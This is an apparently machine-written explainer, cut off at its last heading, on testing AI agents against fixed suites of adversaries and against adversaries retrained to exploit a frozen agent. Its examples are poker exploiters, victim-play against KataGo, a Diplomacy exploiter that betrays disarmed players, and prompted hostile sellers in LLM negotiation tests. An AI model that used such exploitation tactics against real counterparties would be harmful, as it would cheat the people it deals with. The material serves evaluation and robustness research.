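# Fixed adversary suites and retrained adversaries in the evaluation of AI agents

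## What is the difference between a fixed adversary suite and a retrained adversary?

An AI agent that acts on someone's behalf usually has to deal with other agents with different goals. A buying agent haggles with sellers over price, a bidding agent competes with rival bidders, and a game-playing program faces opponents trying to beat it. Before releasing such an agent, its developer needs some idea of how it will perform when others try to exploit it. The two main ways to test this are with a fixed adversary suite and with a retrained adversary.

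A *fixed suite* is a set of adversarial co-players that evaluators build in advance and run, unchanged, on every agent they test. For the buying agent, the suite might hold three sellers: one that opens at triple the going price, one that keeps threatening to walk away, and one that invents a competing offer. A *retrained adversary* is a co-player that evaluators train anew against one particular agent. To test the buying agent, they would have a selling agent bargain with it many thousands of times, with a reward for every extra euro, until the seller found the buyer's weaknesses. The seller might learn, for example, that this buyer accepts any price after the fifth refusal. The fixed suite would reveal that weakness only if one of its three sellers happened to refuse five times.

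### The terms

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far, often with some randomness. The buying agent's policy determines how likely it is to raise its bid, hold firm or leave after each possible history of offers. The *evaluated agent* is the one under test, and a *co-player* is any other agent in the same environment, such as a seller. A *payoff* is a number that scores the outcome for one player. The buyer's payoff could be the value it places on the goods minus the price it pays.

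In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Haggling comes close to this once both sides have committed to the trade, because each extra euro the buyer pays goes to the seller. Most real bargaining is *mixed-motive*, because buyer and seller disagree about the price but both lose if the deal collapses.

A *frozen agent* is one whose parameters the evaluators hold constant while an adversary trains against it. A frozen buyer agent, for example, learns nothing from its bad deals. Freezing also makes the adversary's task much simpler. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that it turns a two-player game into a single-agent problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can tackle.

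The adversary is looking for a *best response*, the strategy that earns its player the most against a given fixed strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines an agent's *exploitability* in two-player zero-sum games in the usual way, as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its "game value", the payoff it would get if both sides played perfectly. Suppose a buyer and a seller divide a fixed surplus of 100 euros, and perfect play would leave the seller with 50. If a seller playing the best response to this particular buyer gets 80, the buyer's exploitability is 30. An exploitability of zero means that no opponent does better against the agent than against a perfect player.

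### Two upper bounds on the worst case

Write u(π, σ) for the evaluated agent's expected payoff when it follows policy π and the adversary follows strategy σ. Let L be the set of adversaries in the suite and Σ the set of every strategy an adversary could possibly use. Then:

- suite minimum = the lowest u(π, σ) over the adversaries σ in L
- worst case = the lowest u(π, σ) over all strategies σ in Σ

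Some evaluators report the mean over L instead of the minimum. Every member of L is also a member of Σ, and searching a larger set can only turn up something lower or equal. So

worst case ≤ suite minimum ≤ suite mean.

A retrained adversary is a single strategy, call it σ̂, and it too belongs to Σ. The same argument gives

worst case ≤ u(π, σ̂).

In a zero-sum game the second relation becomes an equality if σ̂ is a true best response, because whatever it wins the agent loses. (In a mixed-motive game the co-player that earns the most need not be the one that does the agent the most harm.)

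Both methods therefore err by making the agent look safer than it is. Papers on games usually express this as a lower bound on exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which trains exploiters against an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, describes its result as a lower bound because an optimal exploiter might find better exploits than the trained network did.

Either bound can be the tighter one. If training succeeds, the retrained adversary's bound is at least as tight as the suite's, but if training stalls, a hand-written seller may do more damage than the trained one. An evaluator who has both numbers can take the lower, which is still an upper bound on the worst case and is never looser than either alone.

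### A worked example: rock-paper-scissors

If a win in a single round of rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the game is zero-sum. Its value is 0, because a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 has an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent.

The evaluated agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. One adversary in the suite always plays rock, and the other always plays scissors. Against always rock, the agent wins with paper and loses with scissors, so its average score is 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1. Against always scissors, it wins with rock and loses with paper, so it scores 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. The agent therefore comes out ahead of both adversaries in the suite, with a minimum score of +0.1 and a mean of +0.15.

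An adversary that trains against this agent does best by always playing paper. Paper beats the agent's rock and loses to its scissors, so the agent's payoff is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Mixing in other moves cannot lower the payoff further. If the adversary plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities a, b and c, the agent's payoff is 0.1a − 0.3b + 0.2c. This is a weighted average of 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, so the worst case is −0.3 and the agent's exploitability is 0.3.

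The same game shows how a retrained adversary can fail to find the best move. If the adversary never tried paper during training, it would settle on rock and the result would be +0.1, no better than the suite's. If training stopped early, while the adversary was still playing scissors, the result would be +0.2, which is looser than the suite's.

Suppose next that the developer knows the suite and tunes the agent to it. Let r, p and s be the agent's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. Its payoff is p − s against always rock and r − p against always scissors. Rock does better than scissors against both, so the developer sets s to 0. The lower of the two payoffs is then highest when they are equal, so p = r − p. Since r + p = 1, this gives r = 2/3 and p = 1/3. The suite minimum rises from +0.1 to +1/3. Against always paper, the tuned agent loses two rounds in three and ties the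 rest, for a payoff of −2/3.

| Agent (rock / paper / scissors) | Against always rock | Against always scissors | Suite minimum | Against always paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (50% / 30% / 20%) | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Tuned (2/3, 1/3, 0) | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| Uniform (1/3 each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The suite ranks these three agents in the reverse of their order by worst case. The tuned agent has the best suite score but is the easiest to exploit, and the uniform player, which cannot be exploited, comes last. Rerunning the suite would never expose the change in the tuned agent, but an adversary retrained against that agent would expose it as soon as it tried paper.

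A larger system showed a similar effect. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing programs and improve them by testing them against benchmark opponents, which stayed fixed until the programs became too strong for them. One of the resulting components guesses an opponent's hidden information from the opponent's past actions. Switching it on raised exploitability from 0.9074 to 1.2074 in Leduc poker, a small research version of the game, and from 0.4748 to 0.5703 in Liar's Dice. Their explanation is that a worst-case adversary can cause wrong guesses by acting deceptively. They had never selected the programs for low exploitability.

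### How loose the bounds are in practice

In the one-round game, the suite is easy to fix by adding an adversary that always plays paper. The suite minimum then equals the worst case for every possible agent, because the suite covers all three moves. When the game repeats and players can react to earlier rounds, there are too many possible strategies to list. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) counts about 3.5 billion distinct situations for a player that remembers only the last ten rounds.

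Their benchmark is a fixed suite of 43 programs from tournaments of the early 2000s, with matches of 1,000 rounds. They estimated each program's exploitability first as the most that any program in the suite won from it, and then as the most that any of eight newly trained opponents won from it. The averages were 316.1 and 420.3 points per match, so the suite's average was 75.2% of the retrained adversaries' average. For most programs, the share was between 50% and 100%.

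That is a decent result for a method that needs no training, but it depends on the suite happening to contain the right opponent. One of the programs plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. The best response is to play rock every round, which nets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round, or 400 per match. The suite includes a program that does this, and the measured figure was 399.8. Another program takes its moves from the digits of pi, so it is deterministic. An opponent that knew the sequence would win all 1,000 rounds, but the most that any program in the suite won from it was 81.

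Adding the strongest known player to the suite does not necessarily help either. Timbers and colleagues played a nearly perfect Leduc poker strategy against a weak learned agent and found that it won only 30% of the maximum possible winnings against that agent. A strategy designed to be safe against every opponent is not designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses uniformly at random only ties on average with someone who always plays rock.

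Retrained adversaries can also miss weaknesses. In two-player Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared their trained exploiter with "local best response", a hand-built exploiter that estimates the opponent's hidden cards, looks a short way ahead and judges positions by a rule of thumb. Local best response is not quite a suite member, because it consults the frozen agent's policy as it plays, but nobody trains it against that agent. Against a policy that plays at random, the trained exploiter recovered 98.9% of the known exploitability and the hand-built one 64.6%, because exploiting random play takes several steps of lookahead, which the hand-built one lacks. Against a policy that always calls, the trained exploiter recovered 69% and the hand-built one 99.1%, because the hand-built one's rule of thumb assumes an opponent who always calls.

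Training an adversary can also fail. The same group trained exploiters against a chess program saved at different stages of its own training. They found an exploit for the version saved after 50,000 training steps but none for versions saved after 100,000 or more. They think the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from. Failure to find an exploit could therefore mean either that the agent is robust or that the exploiter never began to learn.

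One way to tell these apart is to test the adversary on agents whose exploitability is already known. Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, did this for bidders in simulated takeover auctions, a setting fairly close to the buying agent's. He created bidders of known weakness by blending a near-optimal strategy with random bidding, then trained an adversary against each. The adversary measured a true exploitability of 0.900 as 0.903, with the slight excess due to sampling noise, and 0.043 as 0.039, but it measured 0.020 as only 0.011. Its estimates were therefore reliable down to about 0.04. With three private signals per bidder instead of one, they were reliable only down to about 0.10. In an auction with eight signals, which is too large for exact calculation, the adversary found nothing to exploit in the trained bidders. It would be a stretch to conclude that their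 exploitability is below 0.04, since the threshold had already risen to 0.10 with three signals. Naboulsi calls the figure a lower bound and does not present it as a certificate. He also scored the auctions by the difference between the two bidders' profits. This makes them zero-sum but, as he notes, gives each bidder a reason to reduce its rival's profit, which a bidder who cares only about its own profit would not have.

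A less demanding precaution is to train several adversaries and keep the most damaging one. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses three adversaries, each built by a different method, and still calls the result a lower bound on exploitability.

### Which method for which decision

If a seller from the fixed suite, or a newly trained one, reliably gets the buying agent to overpay, the agent has a weakness and its worst case is at least that bad. A good result from either method establishes much less, and its value depends on the decision being made.

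A fixed suite is useful for comparing this month's agent with last month's because it takes little compute and both agents face the same opponents. By contrast, Timbers and colleagues needed 68 specialised chips for a day to train an exploiter in a large game. A retrained adversary is more realistic when deciding whether to release an agent among strangers who can probe it as often as they like. An agent that meets each co-player for only one short encounter falls between these two cases, because its co-players may never find an exploit that takes a million practice games to discover.

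Developers also care about more than the worst case. Lanctot and colleagues argue that an agent should both earn high rewards and resist exploitation. Their suite includes a program that plays uniformly at random, which cannot lose on average to any opponent but also gains nothing from opponents that are easy to beat. In chess, as Timbers and colleagues observe, a strong program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. The two differ in how hard the losing line is to find, and measuring that requires an adversary that has to search for it.

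## What can a fixed suite of co-players measure?

Melting Pot, a public test suite from DeepMind, evaluates agents with fixed co-players on a large scale. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version, with about 85 test situations in 21 small video-game worlds for two to sixteen players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 250 situations in more than 50 worlds.

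### How a test runs

A Melting Pot test, called a *scenario*, combines a *substrate* (the game world and its rules) with a *background population* (the co-players that the evaluators supply). The agents being evaluated are the *focal population*. Developers can train these agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents first meet the background population in the test. They don't train during the test, though they can react to what a co-player does within an episode.

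In the substrate Clean Up, seven players collect apples near a river. The river gets dirty, which slows the growth of the apples. Cleaning it benefits everyone but earns the cleaner nothing. Agents that practise only with each other may settle into a routine in which particular agents do all the cleaning. In one scenario, four of them play with three bots that eat apples and never clean, and a group with such a routine is likely to do badly.

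Leibo and colleagues call this *resident mode*, because the evaluated agents outnumber the bots. In *visitor mode* the bots are the majority, and the test is often whether a newcomer can pick up their conventions. For example, three agents might join four bots that alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. In *universalization* mode there are no bots, and copies of a single policy fill every seat. This exposes agents that do well only when others do the work.

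The score is the *focal per-capita return*, the average total reward of the evaluated agents. Let c_i be 1 if an evaluated agent sits in seat i and 0 if a bot does, and let R_i be the expected total reward for that seat. With N seats and m evaluated agents,

focal per-capita return = (c_1 R_1 + c_2 R_2 + … + c_N R_N) / m.

If the four evaluated agents in Clean Up earn 45, 20, 10 and 5, the score is their average, 20, regardless of what the bots earn. The average doesn't show that one agent earned only 5. Evaluators can also average the bots' rewards to see whether the evaluated agents harm others. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward generally left the bots better off than selfishly trained agents did.

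Raw rewards differ greatly between games, so both versions of Melting Pot rescale them, with 0 for the worst agent tested and 1 for the best. Usually the worst is a player that acts at random and the best is an agent trained directly on the test scenario. The Melting Pot papers call the latter an "exploiter", but it plays in the evaluated agents' place to provide a reference score and is not a hostile co-player. The scale can mislead, as in a substrate called Coins, where every trained agent appeared to do well because the random player did so badly. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate. In eleven other scenarios, the exploiter did no better than the random player, which can make other agents' scores look too high.

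### How the designers made the bots

Melting Pot's designers trained most of its bots with altered rewards. To get a bot that sticks to rock in a rock-paper-scissors game, they rewarded it for playing rock. Where one reward could not produce the behaviour they wanted, they trained a bot in several simple skills and wrote a short program to switch between them. One Clean Up bot of this kind cleans only if others are cleaning.

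The bots also had to cope with evaluated agents that did not exist yet, so the designers trained them alongside other bots that were likely to behave like those agents. They then ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected any that failed to show the intended behaviour. This check does not measure how much a bot harms the evaluated agents. A free rider passes if it reliably free-rides, even if another way of free-riding would harm them more.

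Only some of the bots are exploitative. The clearest cases in the 2021 version are these:

| Game | Exploitative bots | What they do | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Free riders (3 of 7 players) | Eat apples and never clean | Keep the river clean without them |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defectors (2 of 8) | Mostly collect the items that commit them to defecting | Avoid them and cooperate with the others |
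| Chicken | Hawks (3 of 8) | Play the aggressive move, which is worst for both if both play it | Avoid meeting them with the same move |
| Chicken | "Gullible" bots (7 of 8) | Look for players preparing the peaceful move, then attack them | Feign the peaceful move, then play the aggressive one |
| Commons Harvest | "Zappers" (2 or 6 of 16) | Fire at other players and strip apple patches that then cannot regrow | Drive them away from the patches |

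Other bots cooperate unconditionally, or cooperate until someone defects. The stated aim for a visiting agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to exploit unconditional cooperators. A high overall Melting Pot score therefore reflects both resisting exploitation and exploiting others. An evaluator who cares only about resistance has to select the scenarios that test it.

The 2021 results show why testing agents only against each other is not enough. In two coordination games, agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well among themselves as selfishly trained agents did. When the group-reward agents played with the bots, their scores fell closer to random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate and so became exploitable by defectors. "Exploitable" may be a little strong, since the bots in those two games mostly stick to a convention or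 a safe choice and were not designed to profit from cooperators. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained to maximise the group's reward did significantly better than random.

### Adversaries from tournaments, scripts and prompts

Evaluators can also collect adversaries instead of training them. The 43 rock-paper-scissors programs from the previous section are 25 tournament entries, mostly by independent programmers, and 18 seed programs, some deliberately weak. Lanctot and colleagues report each player's average points per 1,000-round match, which is the suite mean, and the most that any single program wins from that player, which is the suite minimum with the sign reversed.

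| Player | Average points per match | Most lost to any one program |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second tournament | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| PopRL, trained against the 43 programs and a similar learner | 258.00 | 10.98 |
| Phasenbott, a tournament entry | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model with no special training | 201.00 | 45.80 |
| Uniformly random play | 0.00 | 9.31 |
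| Always rock | −610.20 | 1000.00 |

Chinchilla received the rules and the moves so far, predicted the opponent's next move and played whatever beat it. PopRL scored higher, but the comparison is unfair because PopRL had practised against the programs used in the test. Several standard learning algorithms had practised only against another learner of the same type, never against an opponent with exploitable habits, and averaged 18 points at most.

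A scripted adversary can also betray its co-players. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and fight over a map of Europe. Each winter, a player earns points equal to its number of supply centres (valuable territories) minus its number of military units. Everyone can gain by disarming, but a disarmed neighbour is easy to invade.

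Their exploiter starts as an ordinary GPT-4 player, negotiating and disarming with the rest. After three years, or sooner if the other players are down to ten units, it switches to a conquest policy that an earlier project had trained by reinforcement learning. Once it has captured more than ten supply centres, or two years remain, it switches back to GPT-4, disbands its army and collects points. The group had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, which worked significantly less well. The exploiter reacts to the state of the game, but it is still a fixed adversary because it follows the same rules whichever model it faces.

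They scored the exploiter by comparing its points with what the same country earned when all seven players used the evaluated model. With two exploiters, they counted only the less successful one's gain, and then took the best result over several choices of countries. One exploiter was enough to beat this baseline against the language models of 2023. Adding a second lowered the score because the two had to share their conquests. In the game records, agents disarmed beside an aggressive neighbour, failed to organise a joint defence, and credited the exploiter with peaceful motives long after it had attacked. The rules do not seem to force this outcome. The group proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, early disarmament can be stable if the other players seize the territory of anyone who breaks the agreement.

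Prompts are an even simpler way to make adversaries. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to buy goods and then tested it against hostile sellers. The sellers were all the same model with the same bargaining instructions, and differed only in a short added paragraph that told them to beg, to insult and threaten, or to refuse almost every offer. Each buyer bargained four times over each of the same 128 products. When a mutually beneficial deal is possible, a buyer scores 1 for paying only the seller's cost and 0 for spending its whole budget. It also scores 0 for ending without a deal, and −1 for offering more than its budget.

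| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding | Mean of the three hostile sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained buyer (30 billion parameters) | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 | 0.437 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.073 | −0.019 | 0.112 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 | 0.096 |
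| Same 30-billion model, untrained | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 | −0.181 |

The trained buyer ranks first in every column. But it learned to bargain against the same seller model that plays all the hostile roles, so this tests how it handles new behavior from a familiar opponent.

### Mean or minimum?

The mean over a suite can improve while the worst result gets worse. Lanctot and colleagues tested a simple learner that keeps separate records for each recent sequence of moves. When they lengthened its memory from one round to two, its average score rose from 169.88 to 174.44 points, but its biggest loss to any one program also rose, from 63.99 to 121.79. An evaluator would therefore choose the longer memory if ranking by the mean, but the shorter if ranking by the biggest loss.

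The mean also depends on which co-players are in the suite. Adding ten copies of the program that always plays rock would raise the average score of any agent that is good at spotting it, but would leave the agent's true minimum unchanged.

For a safety test this favours the minimum, but one problem with the minimum is noise. A uniformly random player breaks even on average against everyone, yet its measured worst loss was 9.31 points. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to taking the largest of many noisy estimates, and to the programs' deterministic random-number generators. A rough calculation suggests that noise alone could account for most of it. A single match against a random player has a standard deviation of about 26 points. If each program's figure averages 50 matches, the standard error is about 3.7 points, and the worst of 43 such figures will typically be about 8 points below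 zero. The Welfare Diplomacy score has the same bias, since it takes the best result from several exploiter line-ups, each played only once.

The minimum may also come from an adversary against which no agent can do well. In the negotiation study, every buyer has its lowest score against the unyielding seller. A buyer that rejected every offer would score 0 against all three hostile sellers. Ranked by minimum, it would place above every buyer in the table except the trained one, but its mean would also be 0, well below GPT-5.4's 0.168. It makes sense to report both the minimum and the mean, along with the result against each adversary and a rough estimate of what a good agent could achieve there.

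### What fixed suites do well

A fixed suite allows a fair comparison between agents only if the test conditions stay the same. In the first version of Melting Pot, V-MPO ranked first among the three learning algorithms, followed by OPRE and A3C. In the second, a revised A3C came first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component they added to A3C, but they could not be sure because they also added scenarios and changed the computing set-up.

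Lanctot and colleagues relied on their 43 programs for most of their measurements partly because doing so was cheap. But even a fixed suite can be expensive to run. Most games of Welfare Diplomacy used more than three million tokens (word fragments) of prompts, which limited Mukobi and colleagues to five games per condition.

Other people can also repeat the test. The rock-paper-scissors programs are over twenty years old and still run, as part of a free software library. Suites built on commercial language models may not last as long. The Welfare Diplomacy exploiter, for example, needs a particular version of GPT-4, which only the model's provider can keep available.

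Because the designers chose each adversary's behaviour, a failure suggests a possible cause. If an agent does well with reciprocators in Clean Up but badly with free riders, the developer can start by examining how it responds to free riding. Comparison with a neutral co-player makes the diagnosis more reliable. Liu and colleagues attribute the general-purpose reasoning models' poor results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". Yet GPT-5.4 also bargained poorly with the ordinary seller, and its reward was only 0.022 lower with the begging one, a difference within sampling error. Begging had a larger effect on the trained buyer, which closed 77% of its deals instead of 92% and got worse prices on those it closed.

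The same comparison can also show which abilities an agent has lost between versions. Agapiou and colleagues saved copies of their agents at intervals during training and ran every copy through every scenario. An overall score can hide such a loss, as it did in the negotiation study. Between training steps 12 and 20, the buyer's opening offers became so low that the seller kept walking away, and the buyer's rate of completed deals fell to its lowest point of the run. Its average reward only levelled off, because a few very good deals made up for the lost ones. The seller stayed the same throughout, so the change had to come from the buyer.

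### What a pass establishes

If an agent reliably scores below a pass mark t against one co-player, its worst-case score is below t, however well it does against the others. The evaluator still has to rule out noise and check that t was achievable. In Melting Pot's cooking games, for instance, the 2021 agents scored no better than random even when playing with each other, so their low scores reflect a lack of basic skill rather than a weakness with unfamiliar co-players.

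A pass supports a much narrower claim. An agent that scores at least t against every member of the suite will also average at least t against a co-player that picks one member at random and imitates it for the whole episode. If only the suite mean reaches t, the claim covers only a co-player that picks each member with equal probability. Neither result guarantees anything about other co-players, including those that combine the suite's own behaviours in a new way. For example, an agent might handle a suite containing a peaceful GPT-4 player and a player that attacks from the first turn, but still lose to the Welfare Diplomacy exploiter, which attacks only after the others have disarmed.

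Passing a fixed suite may still be some evidence of how an agent will do against similar co-players, though results can fall a long way even within one family of opponents. When Lanctot and colleagues trained an agent against all 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, it averaged 220 points per match. When they trained it on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, it averaged 120 to 130. Developers make this problem worse when they tune an agent to the suite itself. The trained buyer's reward also dropped, from 0.499 against the insulting seller to 0.408 against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that was absent from its training and had no instructions to be hostile.

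## How is an adversary trained against one particular agent?

Freezing the evaluated agent gives the adversary a fixed problem to solve. In any given situation, the frozen agent chooses each action with a fixed probability, so the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. If both agents were learning, a move that worked against the opponent might stop working as the opponent changed.

What remains is a *Markov decision process*, the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and a rule for how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the adversary plays a and the agent plays b. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the frozen agent plays b in state s. The adversary then faces

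P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

The sum runs over the agent's possible actions, so the agent's behaviour is now part of the transition rule. Timbers and colleagues point out that an optimal policy for this problem is exactly a best response to the agent.

A frozen agent can still react to events within an episode, so the state has to include anything the agent remembers. If the agent has hidden information, such as cards, the adversary's state is only what the adversary has seen, and the transition rule also averages over what the agent might be holding.

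Suppose some goods cost a seller 40 euros and the frozen buying agent keeps offering 60. After each refusal the buyer walks away with probability 10%, but if it stays after the fifth, it will pay any price up to 100. The seller's state is the number of refusals so far. Accepting at once earns 20 euros. Accepting after one to four refusals earns less on average, from 18 euros down to 13, because the buyer sometimes leaves. Refusing five times and then asking for 100 earns 60 × 0.9⁵, or about 35 euros on average, so that is the best response. This example has only six states, but two-player no-limit Texas hold'em can have more than 10^160 decision points, so an adversary there has to learn from practice or use shortcuts.

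### The training loop

Most of the methods below are versions of this loop:

```
freeze the evaluated agent's policy π
initialise the adversary's policy σ (at random, or from an existing agent)

repeat:
    play a batch of episodes, σ against π
    update σ to raise the adversary's payoff; leave π unchanged
    at intervals, measure σ with exploratory moves switched off
until the budget runs out or the measured payoff stops rising

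choose one version of σ
play fresh episodes of that version against π
report the adversary's mean payoff and its standard error
```

The fresh episodes keep a lucky training score from inflating the result. Some evaluators instead average over the end of training. *Beyond Reasoning* tested each exploiter of its Liar's Poker agent, Solly, for 1,000 rounds after every 5,000 training steps and reported the average of the last ten tests. This avoids picking a lucky peak, but it understates the exploiter's strength if its play got worse late in training.

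### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, a hand-built exploiter that needs no training. Timbers and colleagues later used it for comparison. The exploiter starts by treating all of the bot's possible two-card hands as equally likely. These are the 1,326 two-card hands in a full deck, minus those that contain the exploiter's own cards. After each action by the bot, the exploiter looks up how likely the bot would have been to take that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

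It then estimates what each of its own options is worth, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards. Let P be the chips in the pot, c the chips needed to call, and w the exploiter's chance of having the better hand at the end. Calling is worth

wP − (1 − w)c.

For a raise of r chips, let f be the probability that the bot folds immediately, and w′ the exploiter's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Raising is worth

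fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + r) − (1 − w′)(c + r)].

With 100 chips in the pot, 50 to call and a 40% chance of winning, calling is worth 40 − 30 = 10 chips. If the bot folds half the time to a raise of 100, and the exploiter wins 30% of the remaining hands, raising is worth 50 + 0.5 × (60 − 105) = 27.5 chips. The exploiter raises with the weaker hand because this bot folds so often. If no option is worth more than zero, the exploiter folds.

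The method needs detailed access: the bot has to supply its action probabilities for every hand it could be holding, and not just for the hand it has. In return, Lisý and Bowling could test bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition that nobody could evaluate exactly. In the 2016 competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand decided each match among the top three bots (the big blind is a forced opening bet). They tested the second- and third-placed bots, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older entries called Hyperborean and a "full-card" bot described below. These are the exploiter's average winnings, in big blinds per hand:

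| Options given to the exploiter | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-card bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all four rounds | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything, last two rounds | 4.04 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5.06 | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

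A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. All four competition bots lost more than 3 big blinds per hand, so against a worst-case opponent each would have done better to fold every time. This weakness did not show in their tournament results, which came from playing each other. Slumbot had beaten Act1 head to head, but Act1 was harder to exploit.

The likely cause is that these bots group similar hands together to keep their calculations manageable. Against the Hyperborean bots, the exploiter won almost as much when it used only bet sizes that the bots had planned for, so unfamiliar bets were not the main problem.

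The third row of the table shows a weakness of the method. More options can't make a true best response do worse, but local best response is greedy, and when every bet size is available from the first round, it bets too much too early. An evaluator who ran only that setting would have measured both Hyperborean bots as less exploitable than a player who always folds.

The full-card bot distinguishes every hand but plans for only four actions. When the exploiter was limited to the same four, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although an exact best response with those actions wins 0.09. When the exploiter could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.40. This bot's weakness was against bets it had not planned for, and the exploiter found it only once it could make those bets.

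### Learning the exploiter

Timbers and colleagues kept the tracking of hidden cards but replaced the poker rule of thumb with a neural network trained by playing against the agent. Before each move, their exploiter simulates many continuations of the game, each time drawing the agent's hidden cards from the updated probabilities. It queries the agent's actual policy for the agent's moves, and for its own it favours moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the outcome.

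The exploiter then picks a move according to how often the simulations chose it. The network trains on the search's choices and on the final results, so the next search starts from better estimates. The same method works in poker, chess, Go and board games with hidden information.

The search needs the agent's action probabilities in every position it visits. If an agent returns only a single action, the evaluator can query it repeatedly or train a second network to imitate it. An imitation also helps when the agent is slow. Errors in the imitation weaken the exploiter, but Timbers and colleagues note that the result is still a valid lower bound on exploitability. The bound is valid because the exploiter uses the imitation only to plan and plays its scored games against the real agent.

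Timbers and colleagues checked the method on players simple enough that the exact answer was known. They report that against random play, the exploiter earned 98% of the best-response payoff in Leduc poker, 95% to 97% in three small versions of the card game Goofspiel, and 96% to 99% on four small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard. In no-limit hold'em, it won 47.9 big blinds per hand from a player that randomly calls or raises, compared with 24.4 for the best result with local best response.

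The exploiter's share of the best-response payoff depends on the opponent. In limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, it earned the full payoff against a player that always folds, but 89% against one that always raises. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge that these test players also behave the same way whatever happens in the game, so a good result against them is weak evidence of how the exploiter would do against a subtler agent. For that reason, the researchers added opponents that approximate optimal play but still have known weaknesses.

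### Starting from scratch: victim-play in Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, using a method they call *victim-play*. Go programs normally train by self-play, in which one network plays both sides and learns from both. In victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own turns, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

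The attacker is assumed to have "grey-box" access to KataGo, meaning it can run the network on any position but cannot see its parameters. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access.

The adversary's search also had to change. An ordinary Go program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense in self-play. An adversary that did this against KataGo would be planning for its own replies instead of KataGo's. The simplest version of the modified search takes the replies directly from KataGo's network, ignoring that KataGo may search before it moves. A second version averages the network's output over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does by default. A third simulates KataGo's full search, which multiplies the computation by the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

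The accuracy of this prediction can greatly affect how often the adversary wins. One adversary was trained against KataGo without search and then played against a KataGo that searched very lightly. The adversary won 88% of its games when it simulated that search in full, but only 15% when it used the simplest version of the prediction.

Wang and colleagues started from a random network because their access rules did not allow copying KataGo's parameters, and because they thought a random start would encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of simply becoming a better Go player. But a random network loses practically every game against a strong opponent, so it learns nothing from wins and losses. They therefore trained the network to predict details as well, such as which player would end up owning each point on the board, so that it could learn from lost games too. They also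 used a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly strong opponents. The adversary first played older, weaker versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more.

The resulting adversaries beat KataGo at superhuman settings but lose to amateurs. Wang and colleagues were looking for this pattern because it shows that an adversary is exploiting a specific weakness. A program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would also prove that KataGo is exploitable, but researchers would learn little about why.

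### Starting from the agent itself

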